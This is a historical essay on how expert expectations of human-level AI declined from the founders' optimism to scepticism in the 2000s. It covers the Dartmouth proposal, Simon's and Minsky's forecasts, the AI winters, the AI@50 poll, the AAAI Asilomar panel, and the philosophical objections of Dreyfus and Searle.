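# How Expectations That AI Would Surpass Human Cognition Fell and Returned, 2000 to 2026

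## What did the founders of AI expect machines to do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as understanding a sentence, proving a theorem, recognising a face or planning a journey. The field dates from the mid-1950s, and several of its founders expected machines to match human thought within about a generation. Machines did not, and by the early 2000s many researchers had stopped talking about the goal. The expectation came back after 2010, as neural networks (programs that learn from examples) and the computing power available to train them grew.

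Human-level AI means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people do at least as well as they can. Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the current name for AI with human-like breadth of ability. The term spread only in the 2000s, and people define it differently.

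People arguing about human-level AI often conflate whether a machine could match human thought in principle, whether one will do so soon, and what method would get it there. Someone can think human-level AI is possible but centuries away, or think it is close but believe that most laboratories are going about it wrongly. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) already treated possibility and timing separately. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, but in the meantime he wanted to build computers that worked alongside people. He estimated that this partnership would be useful for about 15 years, then added that it might be 10 or 500. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in a study of early AI forecasts.

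### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which suggested a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. McCarthy and Minsky signed it with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information.

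They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal gives no date for a machine with all those features, but the four had bold plans for the summer. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of a list of problems that included using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves.

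They also wrote that the computers of 1955 might well be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If they were right, faster computers alone would not bring human-level AI much closer. Much of the later argument about computing power depends on whether they were right.

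Shannon himself later pointed out a problem with the conjecture. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he agreed that a computer with enough memory could imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, and nobody knew its circuitry in detail or even how its individual components worked.

### Rules and connections

The proposal left the choice of method open. Its list of topics included the idea that much of thinking consists of manipulating words according to rules, and the question of how to arrange artificial neurons in "neuron nets" so that they form concepts. These two approaches became the main traditions of the field.

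In symbolic AI, a programmer writes down facts as symbols, together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A theorem-proving program of this kind starts with axioms and applies the rules, searching for a chain of steps that ends in the theorem. There are usually far too many chains to try, so the programmer adds heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which steps look promising. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the best-known early example, the General Problem Solver. *Allen Newell*, a memoir published by National Academies Press, says the program set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

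A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and contains no such rules. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and the total determines what it passes on. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the connection strengths until its answers improve. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory around 1960, linked light sensors to a layer of such units.

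Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, described for readers of *Fortune* a difficulty that helps explain the appeal of learning from examples. People constantly sort what they see into patterns, often without knowing how, but a researcher who wants to program the same skill has to spell it out. A network that learns would avoid this problem, but early networks were very weak. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, recounts that in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that simple perceptrons could not compute some elementary functions. One was "exclusive or", which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Funding for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing, and symbolic AI dominated the field.

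### The predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, giving a talk he had written with Newell that was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the talk, including a broader claim that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future". Simon gave no date for this. He warned that there were still very few working examples,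 which included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A and one that found proofs of theorems.

Simon's most famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Sources disagree about the deadline. American Heritage (2001) gives it as 1985, which fits the usual dating of the remark to 1965, but Muehlhauser, who went back to the original texts, dates the remark to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. This doubt seems only half justified. Comparative advantage concerns relative cost, so a person may keep a job that a machine could also do if the machine is worth more somewhere else. Simon was forecasting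 machines that could do everything, though not more cheaply than people in every case, and no such machines existed by 1980 or 1985.

In 1961 Minsky, who later headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said cautiously that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article is poor evidence that he did, since it also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

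The British mathematician I. J. Good went further than either man. In an argument that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* reproduces, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

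That chain of steps does not include a date for the first such machine, or the time and effort each round of redesign would take. Good guessed the dates separately, and his guesses changed. In 1959 he estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, provided that anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the explosion. By 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. He also differed from Simon on method. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry".

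Published forecasts probably overstate how widely other researchers shared these hopes, because the optimists left more of a written record than the doubters. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard both McCarthy and Minsky make the optimistic case at the 1961 panel and told McCarthy that he was "not at all converted". The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. A quick arrival was therefore a minority view, though most respondents still expected one within half a century. The survey came after the first disappointments, so it is weak evidence of opinion in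 1960.

### Two winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it decline after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. Most histories of AI list two.

The usual marker of the first is a survey that the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. It was published with other scientists' comments in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill, an outsider who had spent two months on the subject, found that most people in the field admitted to disappointment. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program that must choose among ten possible steps at every stage faces a hundred sequences of two steps and ten billion sequences of ten, so a computer ten times as fast gets only one step further. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion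 quickly cancelled the gains from more powerful machines. The programs that worked did so because programmers had given them detailed human knowledge of one subject, which was a long way from general intelligence. Even so, respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 about machines that might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to contain it. This is fair as history, but he did not answer the complaint that the heuristics had not contained it well enough. He conceded that some colleagues had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and he judged the field "only moderately successful".

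The council cut its funding for AI, and British research took about ten years to recover, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s. In the United States, money from the Defense Department's research agency began to decline by the late 1970s because AI had produced little of clear military use. Not everyone remembers this period as a winter. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But according to the histories that Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun to see by the early to mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be. Minsky also changed his view, and by 1982 he was calling the AI problem one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken.

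Expert systems, a more modest product, revived the field. An expert system stores a human specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, chains the rules together to reach a conclusion about a particular case. One expert system, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

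Older researchers were uneasy. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. The phrase "AI winter" comes from that discussion. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and Senator traces the failure chiefly to how the systems got their knowledge. People had to extract it from specialists and write it in by hand, which was slow and expensive, and because the systems could not learn, people had to keep rewriting it as the world changed. The answers also became unreliable near the edge of what the rules covered. Phillips puts more weight on bad management and on companies that sold tools their customers could not use. Both accounts can be true, but only the hand-written knowledge was a problem for AI as a science,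 and it pushed researchers towards programs that learn from data.

The two winters damaged the founders' hopes differently. The boom of the 1980s was mostly in narrow AI, so its end discredited narrow AI products more than forecasts of thinking machines, which had already become rare. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 in the collection he examined.

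One of Simon and Newell's predictions did come true in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. This was thirty years after their deadline, and Deep Blue ran on far more powerful hardware than they had known. It could do nothing but play chess, though many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would also understand the core of human intellect.

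## How far had expectations fallen in the early 2000s?

In July 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, AI researchers returned to the college for a three-day conference called AI@50. On the first day, the organisers asked the audience when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky had expected machines to come close to this ability within a generation.

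People usually cite these two percentages as evidence that hope had collapsed. They are fairly good evidence of when researchers expected human-level AI, but much weaker evidence that researchers thought it impossible.

### The poll at AI@50

The organisers never published the results, and AI Impacts could not determine how many people had voted (*AI@50 Survey*). Müller and Bostrom (2016) later printed figures from the organisers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The main question drew 123 votes, and a related question about the brain drew 110.

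| Earliest date | Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

Only 23 of the 123 voters, or 19%, expected full simulation within 50 years. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, nearly 60% had expected adult human-level intelligence in that time. The two results are only roughly comparable, because "every aspect of human intelligence" is a stricter standard than the 1972 wording, and the earlier respondents do not seem to have had the option of answering "never". Still, differences in wording alone seem unlikely to account for a drop of about 40 percentage points.

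AI Impacts repeats two objections that Muehlhauser raised to the poll. One is that many of the voters were probably students. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdocs to attend, and nobody has separated their votes from those of the prominent researchers. But these young people worked in the field, so their opinions have some value, and it isn't obvious that they would be more pessimistic than their professors.

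Muehlhauser's other objection, that some people may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness, is more serious. A voter could think that machines would one day do all the work of a scientist and still answer "never", in the belief that the machines would not feel anything. The second column of the table suggests that many voters did something like this. Only 15 people said that nobody would ever understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. If the same people voted on both questions, apart from 13 who dropped out, at least 22 of the 50 who answered "never" to the first gave a different answer to the second. On a third question, about understanding the mental steps of human thought, 21% of the 89 votes were for "never". So the share of the audience who ruled out human-level AI in principle was probably well below 41%.

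The five veterans of 1956 who attended gave very different answers about what AI would be like in 2056. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by then, but not assured. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to do more planning and to incorporate feelings, but to remain below the human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff believed that really smart machines were not far off, and he worried about what people in power would do with them. Minsky talked more about people than dates. He thought progress needed a few bright researchers who would pursue their own ideas instead of their supervisors', and that too many good students were going into business or law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had not been at the original workshop, was the most confident speaker. Based on his forecasts of computer hardware, he expected a machine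 to pass the Turing test within 25 years, meaning that a judge conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. Many in the audience disagreed.

McCarthy's answer is the most instructive because he was also bleak about the state of the field. "AI was a lot harder to develop than was anticipated," he told Bradbury (2006) in *It's a no-brainer*, an *Independent* article on the anniversary. That same year, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that there was still no well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching human-level AI, and that a breakthrough would require new ideas. His own approach was to write common sense down in mathematical logic. One obstacle was that in ordinary logic a conclusion, once proved, stays proved however many facts one adds, whereas people assume that a bird can fly and drop the assumption when they learn that it is a penguin. Logicians had built systems that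 could do this in particular cases, but nobody knew how to do it in general.

The philosopher James Moor, who organised AI@50, gave a similar diagnosis in *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. He said researchers had done some of the hard things early, while some of the easy things had proved almost impossible. You can tell a machine that something is a stairway, but it will not think about going up or down, because it lacks the background knowledge that people collect over a lifetime and take for granted.

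### The retreat into subproblems

Minsky put more of the blame on his colleagues. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," he said in a speech at Boston University in 2003. According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), he accused researchers of giving up on building a fully autonomous, thinking machine. He thought the worst fad was building small robots, because graduate students spent three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

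Minsky was not a neutral judge, since the field had moved away from the kind of work he admired, but some of the people he was attacking agreed with him. In *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, Davies (2005), an AI researcher who felt personally slammed, conceded that the field did not seem to be trying for general human-level intelligence. The one great current project on common sense he could name was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, gave a talk at Stanford in March 2006 titled "Whatever Happened to AI?" In the printed version, *The Voice of the Turtle*, he joked that his audience included formerly active AI researchers who had aged, reformed, given up or redefined the problem.

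The change had begun by 1991, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later headed MIT's AI laboratory, complained in a paper of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and said that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence. He was describing the field as it was then, although people often apply his remark to the 2000s. By the time Minsky gave his speech, a researcher could have gone from a doctorate to a professorship working only on such subproblems.

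*AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), a set of volunteers' notes from a meeting of senior researchers that began on the last day of AI@50, gives an idea of what had replaced the old goal. One panel discussed what might change AI radically in the next few years. Brooks named robots that could handle objects in places such as homes, since existing robots could do little more than navigate. Other panellists named computer interfaces that could hold a conversation, better use of knowledge on the web, and findings from brain imaging. The panel was about the near future, so these modest answers are only weak evidence that the panellists had dropped the larger aim. At another session Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, said that AI had achieved a great deal in some areas of cognition but was not even close to human capability in others.

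The retreat could also be defended. Speech recognition researchers could measure the error rate each year to see whether an idea had helped, but nobody had a comparable way to measure progress towards a thinking machine. Companies had even less reason to care about the larger goal. An executive at Corpora, which made software for judging the sentiment of documents, told Bradbury that technology much simpler than people imagined could already solve many of their problems.

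### Avoiding the name

Some people working on AI preferred not to call it that. *Between the Booms*, a historical essay in Communications of the ACM, traces the habit to the collapse of the market for expert systems. Corporate development groups could no longer win money or respect by associating themselves with AI, so some carried on under other names. During the 1990s the basic idea of an expert system reappeared as "business logic". Universities changed more slowly. AI courses continued and established professors mostly stayed, but grants became harder to get. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s.

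Neural-network researchers usually described their work as machine learning, partly because of stigma and partly because supporters of symbolic AI dominated the field's main societies and neural-network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. The separation was still evident in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to help select its papers and found that few were interested.

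These habits make the field's past look less active than it was. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected 16 published charts of AI's booms and winters and converted them to a common scale. Together, the charts show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet research on the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on web pages so that programs could reason about it and carry out tasks for their users, boomed between 2000 and 2010. The plan relied on logic and knowledge representation, core subjects of symbolic AI, but the standard classification of computer science places it under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen have a stake in this, since they want historians to remember Semantic Web research. Almost all the charts date from 2017 or later, so they are better evidence of how the period looks after deep learning than of how it felt at the time.

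### The AI effect

People could also stop counting successful work as AI for another reason. Once a machine can do something that people had regarded as a sign of intelligence, they often decide that it did not require intelligence. People often sum up this "AI effect" with a line they credit to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

Chess is the standard example. According to Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005), sceptics in the 1960s held that computers would never beat people at chess because it requires intelligence. When computers began winning regularly in the 1980s, the sceptics changed their minds about whether it does. By 2006 even people close to the field spoke with some disdain of Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov. Brock Brower, a writer on AI who served on the steering committee of AI@50, told Bradbury that the victory was a stupendous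 feat of computation by "an idiot savant" with no mental state. McCarthy remarked that chess programs do not know that they are chess programs.

The AI effect, in which critics discount an achievement once a machine manages it, was only partly unfair in the case of chess. Deep Blue showed that early researchers had been wrong to see great chess as a key to the rest of human intellect, because a machine could win by searching through enormous numbers of positions. People therefore had good reason to think less of chess as a test of intelligence after 1997. They were unfair only if they went on to say that AI had achieved nothing, and some came close to that. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) called AI "a tale of failure" since the 1950s, at least by its pioneers' own standards, while granting that it had done much better at building machines for single domains.

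The AI effect therefore explains some of the field's poor reputation, but it cannot explain the vote at AI@50. The organisers asked about every aspect of human intelligence, and Deep Blue fell short of that even by the standard of 1956.

### The AAAI panel

The most considered statement of expert opinion in the decade came from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the panel in 2008. AAAI asked the panellists to consider the prospect that computers would reach "human-level" abilities or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including some of the best-known people in machine learning and robotics, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of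 discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described, about a "coming singularity" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panellists were enthusiastic about what AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science. Horvitz and Selman wrote that biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its own scientists openly called "somewhat disappointing".

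The interim report is the two chairs' summary of what others thought, and it has no vote, no probabilities and no date for human-level AI. Its scepticism is about whether machines would redesign themselves at a runaway pace, which one can doubt while still expecting them to equal people eventually. The report does establish that leading researchers saw nothing urgent in the subject. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had thought future developments needed careful study but no immediate action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist. About five years afterwards, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

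### What was going well

The doubts spread while programs that learn from data, such as those for speech recognition, were steadily improving. In the 1970s many AI researchers believed that a program could not follow English without a great deal of knowledge about the world. A group at IBM, whose work the company did not think of as AI, instead used large amounts of text to calculate how likely each word was to follow another. Their program used these odds to choose between words that sounded alike. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

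Other cases were just as practical. In 1996 commercial cheque-processing machines began using a Bell Labs neural network that read handwritten digits. In October 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a DARPA race over 132 miles of the Mojave Desert. Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told Bradbury that a robot can only guess where the road is, so the car's software worked with probabilities. At AI@50 Eugene Charniak said that statistical methods had taken over language processing because they worked. Peter Norvig described a system there that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, though none of its researchers spoke Arabic.

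Each of these systems did only one job, so none directly contradicted the pessimists' view. But they weakened one reason for pessimism, because they learned from examples, whereas expert systems needed people to write in their knowledge by hand. Few people concluded that the same methods might lead to general intelligence. Neural networks in particular stayed marginal until the 2010s, although Geoffrey Hinton's group was on the AI@50 programme to present more powerful ones.

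Newspaper coverage offers a rough check on the wider mood. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated its optimism about AI's future on a five-point scale, and identified which of a list of hopes and worries it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

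The newspaper's coverage of AI fell from the late 1980s to a low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints about a lack of progress were most common in 1988 and became rarer afterwards, so in the early 2000s the newspaper was mostly writing about other things rather than lamenting AI's failure.

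The study covers one newspaper, and the workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. An article that was hopeful about robot vacuum cleaners also counts as optimism about AI, so the ratio is a poor measure of belief in thinking machines. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know why coverage began rising sharply in 2009, but they note that the rise followed new successes for neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. One article they quote from that year, very likely the same story, describes computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed by advances" and debating whether to limit research. If it is the same story, the Asilomar panel may have helped to put runaway machines back in the news, although it wanted to reassure the public about them.

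### Possibility, date or respectability

Researchers had mostly lost faith in predictions of when machines would become as smart as people. In the 1970s and 1980s, Roger Schank, who had worked on getting computers to understand stories, always told reporters that it would happen within his lifetime. That seemed safe to say because nobody could tell him he was wrong. In *AI?*, Schank (2008) admitted that he no longer believed it, since he was older and the machines were barely closer. He still thought people could build very intelligent machines, but he no longer expected them to be like us.

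Others had lost faith in a method, symbolic AI. Dr. Dobb's Journal (2007) quoted Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, as saying that the symbolic approach had "turned out to be a dead end". For anyone who had spent a career on that approach, this could feel much like losing faith in the goal. But the failure of one method didn't show that the goal was unreachable, and researchers could still try neural networks.

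The goal had also become less respectable. Müller and Bostrom describe general AI as having shrunk to a long-term guiding idea for most of the field, with only a small minority, who had begun to use the name "artificial general intelligence", pursuing it directly. Reputation helps to explain what people worked on and what they called it, but it doesn't explain the AI@50 vote well, because pressing a button on a handset in a crowded hall put nobody's grant at risk. Researchers who privately kept the founders' timetable but were too embarrassed to admit it could have shown it in the poll, yet only 9 of the 123 voters chose a date within 25 years.

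## What were the arguments that a machine could not match the human mind?

Fifty people at AI@50 voted that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The published figures don't include their reasons, but critics had been offering reasons since the early 1960s, and four of their arguments became standard. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers at Berkeley, each made one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, based another on a theorem of mathematical logic. The fourth was the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation about which tasks are hard for machines.

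People often treat all four as arguments that human-level AI is impossible, but they deny different things. A critic may deny that any machine could behave as intelligently as a person. Or he may accept the behaviour and deny that the machine would understand what it was doing, or object only to one method of building it. (Others simply thought the brain too complicated to copy, which is a doubt about how hard the job is.)

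### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

Dreyfus taught at MIT in the 1960s, where students from the AI laboratory used to tell him that philosophers had failed for 2,000 years to understand intelligence and that the laboratory was now succeeding. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, recalls his surprise at finding that Newell and Simon had adopted many old philosophical ideas, such as Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculating and Kant's that concepts are rules. He thought later philosophers had already shown what was wrong with these ideas. He relied mainly on Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly deal with things by using them and only sometimes step back to think about them. Dreyfus made his case in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

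In outline, his argument runs:

1. To act sensibly in everyday life, one has to notice the few facts that matter in a situation and ignore the rest.
2. A symbolic AI program can pick out those facts only by applying rules to stored descriptions.
3. Which rules are the right ones depends on the situation, so the program needs more rules to recognise the situation, and still more to choose among those.
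4. People avoid this regress because practice has changed how things look to them, so that what matters stands out.
5. Therefore no program that consists of stored facts and rules will have a person's skill and common sense.

The best-known version of the difficulty is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts are still true. Suppose a robot in a classroom has stored the facts that the windows are shut, the board is blank, and there is a book on the front desk. The robot then writes on the board. The board is no longer blank, but the windows are still shut and the book has not moved. A teacher takes this for granted, even if the words on the board are "open windows", as Dreyfus points out. If a programmer writes a separate rule for every fact that an action leaves alone, 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts need up to 100,000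 rules. A blanket rule that nothing changes except what the robot touches is much shorter, but it fails when the robot opens a window and the wind blows papers off a desk.

Minsky thought a few million facts about objects and their uses would be enough for common sense. To help a program find the facts it needed, he suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that the situation was a birthday party, which would need another description. He also complained that researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s had avoided the problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings where the programmer decided in advance what could matter. Nobody, he said, had extended the programs built for these settings to ordinary life.

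His hardest case was a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced gambler who learns such a fact can see that it matters. Nobody could have listed all such facts beforehand, because almost anything can turn out to be relevant to anything else.

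These arguments were chiefly against symbolic AI. By 2007 Dreyfus was reviewing attempts to do without stored descriptions, and he judged them by how they handled relevance. He called Brooks's robots an important advance because they kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal model. But they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, like ants, and did not learn. He was more hopeful about the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, based on how rabbits recognise smells, in which experience reshapes the patterns of activity among neurons. Dreyfus did not object to Freeman programming this model on a computer, and even suggested in a footnote that it needed help from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He and his brother had contrasted symbolic AI with brain modelling in the title of an earlier essay,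 *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

The 2007 paper ends with a broader objection. Dreyfus argues that what stands out to a person depends on human needs, body size, ways of moving and culture. Even a good model of the brain could therefore learn to act intelligently in our world only if it came with a detailed model of a body and motives very like ours. He thought that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". If he was right, no method would produce a machine with human common sense.

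A good reply to the main argument goes back to Turing, who pointed out in 1950 that people's behaviour may follow rules they cannot state. Neural networks strengthen this reply. The computer running a network follows exact rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and nobody writes rules about horses or windows. The network gets whatever sensitivity it has to what matters from examples, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people get theirs. So one can accept everything he said about hand-written rules and still reject the conclusion that machines will lack common sense.

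Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s and then lost a game to one. Chess could not settle the matter, though, because a chessboard is a micro-world, where the programmer knows in advance everything that could matter. Language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, are a much better test. They can discuss nearly any everyday situation, and can usually explain why a horse's allergy might affect a bet, although nobody gave them a list of relevant facts. This fits Dreyfus's view that hand-written rules were the wrong approach. But it is strong evidence against his claim that a machine would need something like a human body, at least for tasks people do in words. A defender could answer that the models get their sense of relevance from text written by people who have bodies. That may well be true, but it would only explain how the models do what Dreyfus had said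 could not be done.

Dreyfus also complained that AI researchers assumed an early success was a step towards the final goal, a criticism that applies whatever method they use. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this assumption the "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus's brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Critics who doubt that larger neural networks will lead to general intelligence have made much the same complaint.

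### Searle's Chinese room

Searle was willing to assume that a machine could behave in any way its supporters wanted. He disputed some people's claim that programs such as those of Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could work out the answer from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

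Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a book of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which ones to hand back. He does not know that he is receiving stories and questions about them, or that the symbols he returns are answers. He gets so good at this that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, but the symbols still mean nothing to him.

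The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning like this:

1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Other writers use "strong AI" for any machine with the full range of human abilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* does. Searle argued only that running a program is not enough for understanding, but someone who confuses the two senses may think he claimed to prove human-level AI impossible. He accepted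 that a machine could think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that something else with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

Searle used the Chinese room to argue that a computer could perform perfectly without understanding. Because the argument assumes perfect performance, it sets no limit on what a machine can do. A computer might still fail to match human performance for many other reasons.

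The most common reply is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, but he would still not know that one of the symbols meant "hamburger".

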